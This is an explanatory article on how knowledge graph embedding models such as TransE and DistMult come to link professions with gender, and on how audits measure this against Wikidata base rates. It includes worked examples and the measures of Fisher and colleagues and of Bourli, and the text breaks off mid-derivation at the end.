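# Gender and profession in knowledge graph embeddings: learned association and base rates

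## Knowledge graphs and how embeddings predict missing facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, chemist). Search engines, question-answering services and voice assistants use these graphs. The graphs all have gaps, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts from the recorded ones. Many of these models represent each person, place, profession and relation as a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and use the vectors to compute how plausible a triple is. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of social bias in this area, and it found that the embeddings associate bankers with men and nurses with women. Interpreting this finding requires knowing how a model scores "banker" as a person's occupation and how the person's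 gender can affect that score.

### Triples and gaps

Triples connect entities, which include people, cities, professions and genders. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the actor Leonard Nimoy, whose record includes (LeonardNimoy, profession, Actor) and (LeonardNimoy, starredIn, StarTrek). In a drawing of the graph, entities are points and each triple is an arrow labeled with its relation. The triple (Marie Curie, gender, female) has the same form as the one for Nimoy's profession, and nothing in the format marks gender as more sensitive than birthplace.

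Three public graphs recur in this research. Freebase, which grew out of volunteer editing and automatic extraction, closed in 2016 and passed its data to Wikidata, as Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, recounts. Wikidata is the volunteer-edited graph behind Wikipedia and its sister projects. DBpedia comes from software that extracts facts from Wikipedia's infoboxes. Most experiments run on smaller cuts:

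- FB15k is a Freebase subset with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations.
- FB15k-237 drops FB15k's redundant and inverse relations, which had leaked test answers into the training data, and keeps 14,541 entities and 237 relations.
- FB13 and FB3M are two further Freebase subsets; Bourli used the former and Fisher and colleagues the latter, each alongside Wikidata data.

Knowledge graphs have large gaps. In Freebase, 71% of people have no recorded place of birth, although the schema makes that field mandatory. Nguyen (2017), in *An overview of embedding models of entities and relationships*, adds that 75% have no recorded nationality and 94% have no recorded parents. For DBpedia, Nguyen reports that 60% of birthplaces are missing, while *Type-Constrained Representation Learning in Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports 66%. Researchers therefore usually read a graph under the open-world assumption,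 which treats an absent triple as unknown rather than false. For example, a woman may be an engineer even if Wikidata has no triple linking her to that occupation.

### How a model scores a triple

Link prediction is the task of filling in the missing entity in an incomplete triple. The model tries each candidate in the empty position, scores the resulting triples and ranks the candidates by score.

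The simplest widely used score function belongs to TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced. TransE treats a relation as a displacement. If a triple is true, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector should land near the object's vector:

score(person, occupation, profession) = −‖ person + occupation − profession ‖

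The bars stand for distance, and the minus sign gives shorter distances higher scores. Real models use vectors of 50 to several hundred numbers, but this example uses two. An invented person, Anna, has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the occupation relation is (0.2, −0.8), so their sum is (0.8, 0). The graph contains three professions: banker at (1, 0), chemist at (0.8, −0.6) and nurse at (0, 1). Their distances from (0.8, 0) are 0.20, 0.60 and 1.28, so the model ranks banker first, then chemist, then nurse. Every entity vector here has length 1, a constraint that Bordes and colleagues also impose.

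Anna's vector is closer to nurse (0.63) than to banker (0.89), but the model predicts banker because it applies the relation vector to Anna's vector before measuring the distance to each profession. Fisher and colleagues argue on this basis against using the standard bias tests for word embeddings on knowledge graph models, since those tests compare raw distances between vectors, and the raw distance between a person and a profession does not determine the prediction.

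TransE has a known weakness with relations that allow several answers. Bourli's example is Leonardo da Vinci, who was both a painter and an engineer: the same sum has to land near both professions, which pushes "painter" and "engineer" together whether or not they have much in common. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, replaced addition with multiplication. Their model, DistMult, multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

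score = Σₖ personₖ × occupationₖ × professionₖ

A coordinate raises the score when the person and the profession both have large values of the same sign there, and the relation's value determines how much that coordinate counts. On a subset of Freebase, DistMult ranked the correct object in its top ten 46.7% of the time for relations in which one subject has many objects, compared with 17.4% for TransE.

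This formula is symmetric, meaning that swapping subject and object leaves the product unchanged. DistMult therefore gives the same score to "Anna is the mother of Ben" and "Ben is the mother of Anna". *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) solved this problem with ComplEx, which uses the same product on vectors of complex numbers. ComplEx takes the complex conjugate of the object's vector and keeps the real part of the sum, so swapping subject and object can change the score.

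None of these scores is a probability as it stands. Trouillon and colleagues use a logistic function to turn theirs into probabilities, and Nickel and colleagues note that models trained only to rank need a separate calibration step. Anna's score of −0.20 for banker means only that the model ranks banker above chemist for her. It cannot be read as an 80% chance, or any other probability, that she is a banker.

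### Training against false triples

The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them so that recorded triples score higher than false ones. A knowledge graph contains only true facts, so the training procedure has to create the false triples, called corrupted triples, by replacing either the subject or the object of a true triple with a random entity.

Suppose the graph records Anna as a chemist. The procedure might corrupt (Anna, occupation, chemist) into (Anna, occupation, banker). For each such pair TransE computes the loss

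max(0, margin + distance of the true triple − distance of the corrupted triple)

Bordes and colleagues used a margin of 1 on FB15k. With that margin, Anna's loss is 1 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 1.40. Since this is above zero, the next training step shifts the vectors slightly, moving Anna plus occupation closer to chemist and further from banker. The loss reaches zero once the true triple's distance is smaller than the corrupted one's by at least the margin. Training repeats this process many times over all triples.

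Later work uses many more corrupted triples. Fisher and colleagues drew 1,000 for each true triple and trained the model to pick out the true one from the whole set. They also measured closeness with a dot product instead of a distance, which gives the same ranking of professions if all profession vectors have equal length.

Corruption can produce a true triple, as when "physicist" replaces "chemist" in Marie Curie's record. Yang and colleagues exclude corrupted triples that the graph already contains, but no procedure can exclude true facts that the graph lacks. Training therefore lowers the scores of some true facts because they are missing from the graph.

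### How gender reaches the occupation score

TransE, DistMult and ComplEx store one vector per person and use it for every relation. This shared vector connects gender to occupation, although no rule in the models does so. Nickel and colleagues describe the general effect, in which all facts about an entity shape the same vector and information therefore passes from one triple to another.

In the example, suppose the gender relation is (−0.6, 0), female is at (−0.6, 0.8) and male is at (0.6, 0.8). Anna plus gender is then (0, 0.8), which is 0.60 from both, so the model has no basis for predicting her gender. Training on the triple (Anna, gender, female) then moves her vector to, say, (0.28, 0.96), which puts Anna plus gender 0.32 from female and 0.93 from male. This step doesn't use her occupation triples, but her occupation scores also change, because Anna plus occupation moves to (0.48,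 0.16). The score for banker falls from −0.20 to −0.54, and the score for nurse rises from −1.28 to −0.97.

Real training also tends to put banker on the side she moved away from, because occupation triples pull on profession vectors as well as on people's vectors. A profession ends up near the point where the vectors of its recorded holders, plus the occupation relation, tend to land. In the Wikidata copy that Fisher and colleagues used, 6,664 men and 280 women were bankers. If gender triples have pulled men's vectors to one side, the banker vector tends to move the same way.

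If the score uses squared distance and two profession vectors *a* and *b* have equal length, a fact that moves a person's vector by δ raises the score of *a* relative to *b* by 2δ · (*a* − *b*). For Anna, δ is (−0.32, 0.16) and nurse minus banker is (−1, 1), so nurse gains 0.96 on banker. Banker led by 1.60 in squared distance before the shift, so it still ranks above nurse. In DistMult, the gain is the sum over *k* of δₖ × occupationₖ × (*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ). In both models, gender changes the gap between two professions unless the gain happens to be zero.

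How much gender influences a predicted profession depends on how informative the other facts in a person's record are, such as birthplace, employer and awards. For professions, they may not be very informative. Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021), in *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, trained classifiers to recover an entity's type from its vector. The classifiers separated people from organisations and products very well, but for kinds of scientist, such as chemist or geologist, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) fell below 20. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which people of every profession have the same relations, such as a birthplace and a citizenship, so a model can tell professions apart only by the particular entities those relations point to. "Female" and "male" are two such entities, and they occur in a great many records.

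### Two queries

Audits query a trained model in two ways. The profession query, (Anna, occupation, ?), ranks professions for a given person. The people query, (?, occupation, nurse), ranks people for a given profession. Both use the same scores, but their results can diverge. To show how, we add a man, Ben, whose vector, (0.8, 0.6), fits "male" better than "female".

| Score | banker | chemist | nurse |
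|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, before the gender triple | −0.20 | −0.60 | −1.28 |
| Anna, after the gender triple | −0.54 | −0.82 | −0.97 |
| Ben | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1.56 |

Each row shows the results of a profession query. Banker comes first for Ben and, even after the gender triple, for Anna, so an audit of only the top answers would show no difference between them. Each column shows the results of a people query, where Ben ranks above Anna for banker and below her for nurse. Fisher and colleagues used individual people's profession scores. Bourli also ran the people query, counting the men and women among the highest-scoring people for an occupation.

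A model's accuracy can also depend on whether the missing part of a fact is its subject or its object. On FB15k, for relations in which many subjects share one object, as many people share a gender, TransE placed the missing object in its top ten 66.7% of the time but the missing subject only 18.2% of the time. Occupation is closer to a many-to-many relation, since people can have several professions and each profession has many holders. For many-to-many relations, the figures were closer, at 50.0% for objects and 47.2% for subjects.

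### Models since TransE

TransE is thirteen years old, and newer methods outperform it. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank. A model scores 1 on a test question if it ranks the correct answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and its mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. On FB15k-237, TransE reaches 0.330. *ReaLM* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.467 with a method that builds on a large language model, and *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.502.

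The older embeddings are still in use. ReaLM first trains RotatE, a relative of TransE in which relations rotate vectors instead of shifting them. It then compresses each entity's vector into a short code and adds the code symbols to the language model's vocabulary. Any gender information in the RotatE vectors can carry over into these codes. Another family of models uses graph neural networks, which compute an entity's representation from its neighbours in the graph. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes systems that combine such a network with a score function.

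Foundation models for knowledge graphs differ even more from TransE. *To Learn is to Wander* (Tichelman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several, including ULTRA, TRIX and FLOCK, that predict links in graphs they never trained on. Anna may not have appeared in any training graph, so these models cannot rely on a stored vector for her. As *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) explains, the model starts the entity in the query with a representation of the queried relation and all other entities at zero, then builds up their representations from the graph at prediction time.

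The account of one shared vector per person therefore fits the models that Fisher and colleagues and Bourli audited (TransE, its variant TransH, and ComplEx) better than it fits the newest ones. Gender can still affect predictions in other ways. Wang and colleagues' method finds the 50 entities whose recorded facts overlap most with those of the entity in the query, then re-ranks its candidate answers, giving extra weight to those that hold for these 50 entities. If the graph records gender, all women in it share at least that fact, which counts towards the overlap.

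## Base rates: which gender share, in which population

An audit that finds a model links physicists with men needs a base rate for comparison, and two different proportions are called base rates. The gender share is the proportion of people in a profession who are women, P(female | profession). The profession rate is the proportion of women who hold the profession, P(profession | female). Both can also be calculated for men. In Fisher and colleagues' data, 280 of the 6,944 bankers are women, so women's gender share is 4%. Their profession rate is 280 divided by the number of all women in the graph.

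### Two conditional probabilities

Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(female | profession) = P(profession | female) × P(female) / P(profession)

Writing the same equation for men and dividing one by the other removes P(profession):

women in profession / men in profession = (women's profession rate / men's profession rate) × (all women / all men)

If a graph has as many women as men, the last factor is 1 and the two measures always agree on whether a profession leans male or female. Knowledge graphs usually have several times as many men as women, so the measures can disagree.

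Bourli gives an example with 1,000 men and 100 women, of whom 90 men and 80 women hold some profession. Men make up 53% of the profession's holders, so it leans slightly male by gender share. But 80% of the women hold it and only 9% of the men, so it leans strongly female by profession rate. Women are 8.9 times as likely as men to hold the profession, but because there are ten times as many men, the profession has 0.89 women for every man.

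The right measure for an audit depends partly on the query. When a query returns a list of people, the gender share is the natural comparison for the mix of men and women in the results. The rates at which women and men hold each profession are a closer match for a query that asks for one person's profession.

Bourli classified professions by subtracting women's profession rate from men's. She based this choice on artificial graphs of 100,000 people and 200 occupations, some with equal numbers of men and women and some with 70% men. In the graphs with more men, the models' predictions often tilted further towards men, even for occupations that leaned female, and Bourli concluded that a measure of the data should take the sizes of the two groups into account. The experiment doesn't fully settle whether profession rates are the right measure, because they divide out group size. If group size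 drives the predictions, the gender share may match them better.

She also preferred subtracting the rates to dividing them, because subtraction gives common professions larger scores than rare ones, and common professions supply more of a model's training triples.

The choice of base rate has a large effect on which professions count as female. Bourli's Wikidata subgraph contains 1,681,901 men and 336,187 women, so women are 16.7% of its people, and a profession counts as female when more than 16.7% of its holders are women. A profession that is three-quarters male therefore counts as female. Her list has 275 male professions, 146 female and 79 neutral. Actor, singer, model, writer and television actor lean most strongly female, while association football player, politician and university teacher lean most strongly male.

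A profession is neutral in this scheme if the two rates differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. With these totals, the number of women in a neutral profession can be about 28 above or below 16.7% of its holders, the share in the whole graph, regardless of the profession's size. In a profession with 600 holders, 16.7% is 100 women. The profession counts as female at 128 women (21%) and male at 71 (12%).

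In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) applied the same measure to Wikidata records from 13 countries and regions. Actor, writer, singer and model again scored as female in almost all of them. Activist leaned female in the Middle Eastern data but was neutral in the Western data.

The two measures also disagree in Wikidata12k, a small benchmark with 4,905 men and 717 women. *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) gives the number of men and women in the benchmark's five most common occupations. The last two columns show these counts divided by the benchmark's totals.

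| Profession | Men | Women | Women's share of the profession | Rate among men | Rate among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football player | 1,465 | 14 | 0.9% | 29.9% | 2.0% |
| Politician | 619 | 96 | 13.4% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Writer | 100 | 33 | 24.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Physicist | 108 | 2 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Actor | 67 | 89 | 57.1% | 1.4% | 12.4% |

Three quarters of the writers in the benchmark are men, yet a woman in it is more than twice as likely as a man to be a writer. Politicians are 87% male, but the share of women who are politicians is 0.8 points higher than the share of men who are. That gap is too small to mean much, particularly as Radstok and colleagues report 918 politicians in their text and only 715 in their table. In Bourli's much larger subgraph, politician is the second most male profession.

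### Physicists in four populations

Both measures also depend on which people are counted. The four relevant populations are everyone who works in a profession, those notable enough to qualify for a graph, those in the full graph, and those in the benchmark subset used to train a model. The gender share of physicists varies widely across these populations.

| Population | Women among physicists |
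|---|---|
| Workers (US physicists and astronomers with doctorates, 2023) | 16% |
| People notable enough to record | unknown |
| Full graph (Wikidata, August 2026) | 11.2% |
| Benchmark subset (Wikidata12k) | 1.8% |

The figure for workers comes from a survey of people with doctorates by the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which estimates that 2,650 of 16,750 physicists and astronomers are women. With a standard error of 250 women, the share could be anywhere from about 13% to 19%. The estimate covers only the US and leaves out physicists without a doctorate, so it is a rough guide to the world's physicists.

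No one keeps a register of physicists notable enough for an encyclopedia. In *Quantifying the Gap*, Zhang and Terveen (2021) used professional societies' award lists as a substitute for such a register in five other academic professions (chemistry, computer science, economics, psychology and sociology). They compared these lists with US labor statistics and with Wikidata's records of Americans born since 1950. The award lists and Wikidata both had a much higher proportion of men than the workforce, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.41).

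With only five professions, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but a second comparison in the same study supports its result. Wikidata included more than 90% of the award-winning economists but only about 40% of the chemists, and its coverage of men and women did not differ significantly in any of the five professions. In these fields, much of the drop between the workforce and the graph seems to happen before Wikidata editors decide whom to include.

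The figure for the full graph is from Kronk (2026), *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. Computer scientists show a similar pattern to physicists. Women are 14.8% of the computer scientists in Kronk's data and 19% of US computer and information scientists with doctorates. Of the nurses in Kronk's data, 81.4% are women.

The share of women falls most steeply between the full graph and the benchmark. Radstok and colleagues list two women among Wikidata12k's 110 physicists in their table but report none in their text. Either way, a model trained on Wikidata12k has almost no examples of women in physics.

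Whether an audit finds women overrepresented or underrepresented can depend on the population used for comparison. In one of Radstok and colleagues' tests, DistMult's top 100 candidates for physicist included five women. That 5% is nearly three times women's share in the training data, but less than half their share in full Wikidata and less than a third of their share among US physicists with doctorates.

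For professions in general, the graph and the workforce match only loosely. In *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016) ranked occupations by gender ratio in Wikidata and in US labor statistics and found a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Many occupations could not be compared because they appeared in only one source. The labor statistics had no counterpart to Wikidata's two largest categories, sportsperson and politician, and Wikidata had no lodgings managers.

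### How the graph's proportions arise

A labor survey counts people who work today, while Wikidata covers all of recorded history. The earliest people in Klein and colleagues' data were two men recorded as born in 4203 BCE. Wikidata's physicists therefore include people from generations when few women could study physics.

The share of women generally rises with year of birth. TexLibris, a University of Texas library blog, reports that women are the subjects of 23% of biographies of people born in 1963 and 29% of those born in 1983, based on figures from Humaniki, a tool that counts biographies by gender. Among the Americans in Zhang and Terveen's data, the share stayed between 20% and 25% for birth years from 1950 to 1990, then rose to 42% for 2000. Fewer than 300 people in the data were born in 2000, and part of the rise occurs because actors and singers make up more of the younger group.

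Notability rules narrow the population further. Wikidata asks that each person it includes be described in "serious and publicly available references". Klein and colleagues argue that Wikipedia's notability policies mostly favor people in positions of power, which works against women. The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia page until she won a Nobel Prize, according to ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* (2026).

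However, the filter does not always favor men. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reports that women who are biology professors are now more likely than their male colleagues to have a Wikipedia biography; the gap reversed in 2022. The study covered 146 leading US research universities, so it provides little evidence about other fields or countries.

Editors' interests affect which professions are most common in the graph. Zhang and Terveen found 1,392 professions among the Americans they studied, but the top five accounted for at least 30% of the records in every five-year birth group. For people born between 1986 and 1990, four of the top five were sports dominated by men, and these four made up nearly 46% of the records. American football players were 99.8% men. Adding more of them lowers women's share of all people in the graph without changing their share of physicists. It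 also lowers the proportion of men who are physicists, because it increases the total number of men.

Zhang and Terveen suggest that editors, who are mostly men, write about what interests them. Women make up roughly 10–15% of Wikipedia's editors, according to Koren's *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (2025). Zhang and Terveen had no data on who edits Wikidata, so their explanation remains a conjecture there.

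Bulk imports add people who appear in a convenient source. Radstok and colleagues found that "researcher" was by far the most common occupation in Wikidata, at 20%, and traced this to software that imports people who have written scientific articles. They call this effect availability bias and distinguish it from interest bias, the influence of editors' own preferences.

Graphs extracted automatically from text have a further source of error. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, describe an experiment in which a widely used program for finding names in text made more mistakes with women's names than with men's. Such errors can keep women out of a graph even when the source text mentions them. Kraft and Usbeck also point out that people tend to write about what is unusual, so how often a fact appears in text is a poor guide to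 how common it is in the world.

### Missing values

A person in the graph may lack a recorded gender or occupation. In a Wikidata copy from March 2021, Radstok and colleagues found 9,028,271 people, of whom 7,079,543 (78%) had a recorded gender and 6,359,256 (70%) had a recorded occupation. An audit of gender and profession needs both, and these totals imply that between 49% and 70% of the people had both.

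Zhang and Terveen also required a date of birth and a citizenship, and less than 46% of the 5,477,414 people in their October 2019 copy had all four properties.

Gender coverage was higher in Wikidata's early years. In January 2016 Klein and colleagues found that 96.5% of people in Wikidata had a recorded gender and 58.7% had a recorded occupation. By 2021 gender coverage had fallen and occupation coverage had risen. Bulk imports are a likely reason, because a scientific article's author list is enough to identify someone as a researcher but does not include their gender.

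Kronk's tests rejected the hypothesis that missing values were spread at random. Whether a record stated a gender or an occupation appeared to depend on other features of the record, such as the number of Wikipedia articles about the person or the period of birth. A gender share computed from complete records may therefore not hold for incomplete ones.

### Wikidata's gender gap

Kronk's data, downloaded on August 6, 2026, has the most recent figures. It covers 6,505,428 people, of whom 80.28% have a stated gender. Of those, 28.71% are women and 71.27% are men.

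Earlier figures were lower. Women made up 16.4% of the people in the larger Wikidata graph from which Bourli drew her subgraph, and just under 22% in Zhang and Terveen's 2019 copy of Wikidata. Kraft and Usbeck cite a breakdown of 70% men, 20% women and roughly 10% with no stated gender, or 22% women among people with a stated gender. Klein and colleagues found that women's share rose by about half a percentage point a year between 2014 and 2016. A rise from 22% to 28.7% in seven years would be almost twice as fast.

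Some of that apparent acceleration may come from gaps in the download. Kronk's total is 2.5 million people lower than Radstok and colleagues' count from five years earlier, so the 2026 data is probably incomplete, and the missing records may have a different gender mix from the rest.

The 28.71% is also uncertain because it leaves out people whose records state no gender. Women would make up 23% of everyone in Kronk's data if none of these people were women, and 43% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the figure depends on the omission.

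The gap is wider on English Wikipedia. In March 2026, WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write biographies of women, counted 2,119,863 biographies, of which 430,722 (20.3%) were about women. The share seems to be even lower in other reference works. *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques* (Martel and Villeneuve, 2026) reports a figure of 11.2% for 101 biographical dictionaries and encyclopedias, apparently the share of entries about women.

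Researchers disagree on whether Wikidata only reflects inequality elsewhere or adds to it. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of studies of Wikidata's content gaps, found that their results were inconsistent. Zhang and Terveen found evidence of both. Wikidata's coverage within five academic professions was about as unequal as the award lists, but its heavy coverage of men's sports widened the overall gender gap.

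### How Wikidata records gender

Wikidata has a single property, "sex or gender", which does not distinguish between the two. Klein and colleagues found 36 values in use, including "intersex", "genderqueer" and "fa'afafine", a Samoan gender category. Some were probably mistakes, such as "gay", which belongs under sexual orientation, but the researchers kept every value to show how editors use the property.

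Almost all audits compare only men and women, mainly because few records have any other gender value. In Zhang and Terveen's dataset of 141,562 Americans, the values "male" and "female" covered more than 99.8% of people. "Transgender female" accounted for 0.10%, or roughly 140 people, and "non-binary" for 0.002%, or about three. Three people are too few to estimate a gender share for each profession, and an embedding model would have very few triples from which to learn a vector for "non-binary".

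The standard measures also assume two groups. Bourli's score subtracts one group's profession rate from the other's, and Das and colleagues reuse both the score and the two categories. Wikidata currently gives trans men and trans women values separate from "male" and "female", so an audit that keeps only "male" and "female" leaves them out. Kraft and Usbeck object to the binary treatment, arguing that gender is continuous and that technology should reflect this.

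Some studies have to get people's gender from outside the knowledge graph they examine. DBpedia doesn't record gender consistently, so Radstok and colleagues looked up each person in Wikidata. For award winners who were not in Wikidata, Zhang and Terveen used software that predicts gender from first names and checked the unclear cases by hand. Any errors in these outside sources carry over into the base rate.

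## What it means for a model to associate a profession with a gender

In an invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 200 men and 50 women have engineering degrees. Within each gender, 80% of these degree holders are engineers, and nobody without such a degree is. There are therefore 160 male and 40 female engineers, or 16% of men and 4% of women.

Two models estimate each person's probability of being an engineer. Model A uses only the degree, and model B uses only gender.

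| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a degree | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Woman with a degree | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Man without a degree | 0 | 0.16 |
| Woman without a degree | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average for all men | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average for all women | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both models reproduce the profession rates exactly, so an audit cannot distinguish them by comparing only the averages. Their scores change differently when only a person's recorded gender is changed. For a woman with a degree, this change leaves model A's score at 0.80 but raises model B's from 0.04 to 0.16.

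This dependence of a model's profession scores on gender is a learned association. Model B has one and model A does not. The proportions in a model's predictions don't show whether it has a learned association. Suppose another model gives 0.20 to men with degrees, 0.80 to women with degrees and 0 to everyone else. Its average score is 0.04 for both genders, yet its scores depend heavily on gender.

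Some audits use "bias" in a different sense. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023) and *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata separates Global North from Global South* (Das, Soni and colleagues, 2025) call a model biased if it predicts women's occupations less accurately than men's. A model could pass that test and still have a learned association, for instance if using gender improved its accuracy equally for both groups.

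### A degree that stands in for gender

The definition is harder to accept when another fact in the graph carries the same information as gender. Suppose the graph contains no engineering degrees, but it records that all 1,000 men have degrees from a college that admits only men. A "college model" that gives 0.16 to people with this degree and 0.04 to everyone else gives each person the same score as model B does. But changing someone's gender triple changes only model B's score, so by the definition the college model has no learned association with gender.

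Distinguishing model B from the college model requires changing an input and observing the score, because comparing predictions with outcomes gives the same results for both. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls a fairness criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the protected group and the prediction. Model B and the college model have the same joint distribution, so every oblivious criterion gives the same result for both. Models A and B have different joint distributions because model A gives higher scores to the people who are engineers.

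The distinction matters to someone who wants to know how a model works, but not to a woman whom the model ranks below every man. One could widen the definition so that changing a person's gender also changes whatever tends to go with it. The college degree would then count as part of gender. But the engineering degree, which men in the example are four times as likely to have, might count too, in which case model A would also have a learned association. Choosing which facts to hold fixed therefore requires a view about which differences between men and women a prediction should be allowed to use.

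Real graphs contain many attributes that partly indicate a person's gender. In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) point to given names as a source of bias that an audit could easily miss. They trained classifiers to predict professions from embeddings of Wikidata5m, a large subset of Wikidata. In three of four embedding models, the predictions varied more with given name than with citizenship. Names also differ between countries and generations, so gender is probably only part of the reason.

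In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) tested whether the vectors of Americans in DBpedia contained information about gender. A small neural network predicted a person's gender from the vector with 67–68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also removed the gender triples from the graph and report that the vectors still captured gender, but they give no separate accuracy for that test.

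An embedding model can fall anywhere between models A and B. Four fifths of the engineers in the invented population are men, so the engineer vector, like the banker vector, will tend to lie on the men's side. A man and a woman with the same degree may then get different scores. TransE could learn this association even though gender adds no information once the degree is known.

### From word vectors to a gender direction

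Tests for learned associations began with word embeddings, the vectors a model learns for words from the texts they appear in. The most common test, as Fisher and colleagues recount, is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares the angles between a word's vector and the average vectors of two sets of words, such as male and female terms. Words about science turned out to be closer to the male terms, and words about art to the female terms.

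In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vectors of paired words, such as "father" and "mother" or "brother" and "sister", and extracted the main direction that these differences had in common. They used a word's position along this direction to measure how gendered the word was.

Bourli adapted the idea to knowledge graphs. Text spreads information about gender over many words, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues needed many pairs. In a knowledge graph, every man's record links to the same entity, "male", and every woman's to "female". Bourli therefore used a single difference as the gender direction:

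direction = female − male

projection of a profession = profession · direction

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. In the two-number example with Anna and Ben, male is at (0.6, 0.8) and female at (−0.6, 0.8), so the direction from male to female is (−1.2, 0). Banker, at (1, 0), has a projection of −1.2, which puts it on the male side. Chemist has a projection of −0.96 and nurse has a projection of 0.

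Bourli measured the amount of gender information in a profession's vector by the size of its projection, ignoring the sign. To decide which gender a profession leaned towards, she checked whether its vector had the smaller angle with "male" or with "female". She argued that one pair was enough because these two entities contain all the information about gender. Arduini and colleagues found that gender information survives the removal of gender triples, which suggests otherwise, so the projection may miss some of what a model has learned.

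She also used the analogy test from Bolukbasi and colleagues, which looks for pairs of professions whose vector difference is parallel to the gender direction. With TransE on Wikidata, one of the two best-fitting completions was "female is to model as male is to engineer", with a cosine of 0.91, where 1 means exactly parallel. The test is supposed to consider only related professions, so it excludes pairs whose vectors are more than 2 apart. If the vectors have length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so the limit excludes nothing.

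Kraft and Usbeck also note that Bolukbasi and colleagues had people rate which analogies were stereotypes, but nobody did this for the knowledge graph version. Some other high-ranking pairs in the knowledge graph version, such as "Japanese entertainer" and "businessperson", match no obvious stereotype.

### Comparing the Obamas

Fisher and colleagues objected to tests based on raw distances, which mislead in cases like Anna's, and wanted a measure that uses the model's own scores.

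They first tried the simplest version, subtracting Michelle Obama's score for each profession from Barack Obama's. The professions with the largest differences should then be the most male. Zoologist came first and President of the United States second, but the top 20 also included ballet dancer, which has more women than men in Wikidata. At the other end, the 20 most "female" professions included lawyer, with 55,205 men and 5,691 women, and military commander, with 1,077 men and no women.

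Comparing Donald and Melania Trump produced almost entirely different lists. Only three of the 20 most "male" professions were the same (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist), and only one of the 20 most "female" (editor). Two people differ in many ways besides gender, and the comparison reflects all of those differences.

Averaging over many men and women would cancel out much of this noise, but Fisher and colleagues noted that the averages would also reflect real differences in profession. A larger share of men than women in Wikidata are military commanders, so a model that had only learned people's correct professions would give men a higher average score. In both model A and model B, for example, the average man outscores the average woman by 0.12, although only model B uses gender.

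### One step towards "male"

Their solution was to compare each person with a slightly altered version of the same person. The one-step measure works as follows:

1. Take a person's trained vector and compute how much better it fits "male" than "female", by subtracting the score of (person, gender, female) from the score of (person, gender, male).
2. Move the vector a small step in the direction that increases this difference fastest. Fisher and colleagues used a step size of 0.01.
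3. Subtract the person's old score for a profession from the new one.
4. Repeat this for everyone in the graph and average the results.

A positive result means that making people "more male", as the model represents it, raises their scores for the profession. The rest of the model and the training data stay the same. Changing a person's gender triple and retraining the model is a separate experiment that takes much more computation.

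The measure seems to have little in common with Bourli's projection, which uses no people at all. But in the main experiment by Fisher and colleagues the two are nearly identical. Their version of TransE uses a dot product in place of a distance:

score(person, relation, object) = (person + relation) · object

The difference in step 1 is then

(person + gender) · (male − female)

This increases fastest in the direction male − female, whoever the person is. With a step size of α, the new vector is person + α(male − female), and the change in the score for a profession is

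(new person + occupation) · profession − (person + occupation) · profession = α (male − female) · profession

The person's vector cancels out. Everyone in the graph gets the same change, so averaging over millions of people gives the same number as testing one. That number is the step size times the projection, with the opposite sign because Bourli's direction runs from male to female. (If the direction is first scaled to length 1, the two measures also differ by its original length, which is the same for all professions.)

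This derivation weakens the objection to comparing vectors directly. The objection holds for a person and a profession, because the occupation relation comes between them. But for a profession and the two gender entities, the one-step measure reduces to a direct comparison, the profession's dot product with "male" minus its dot product with "female". The word embedding test differs mainly in using angles, which ignore vector length. The derivation also shows that doubling the step in TransE doubles every score but leaves the ranking of professions unchanged. This qualifies a remark by Fisher and colleagues that the result for TransE does not depend on the step size.

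### What changes with a distance

Most versions of TransE use a distance. If the score is the negative squared distance, −‖person + relation − object‖², the step is still the same for everyone, at 2α(male − female). The change in a profession's score becomes

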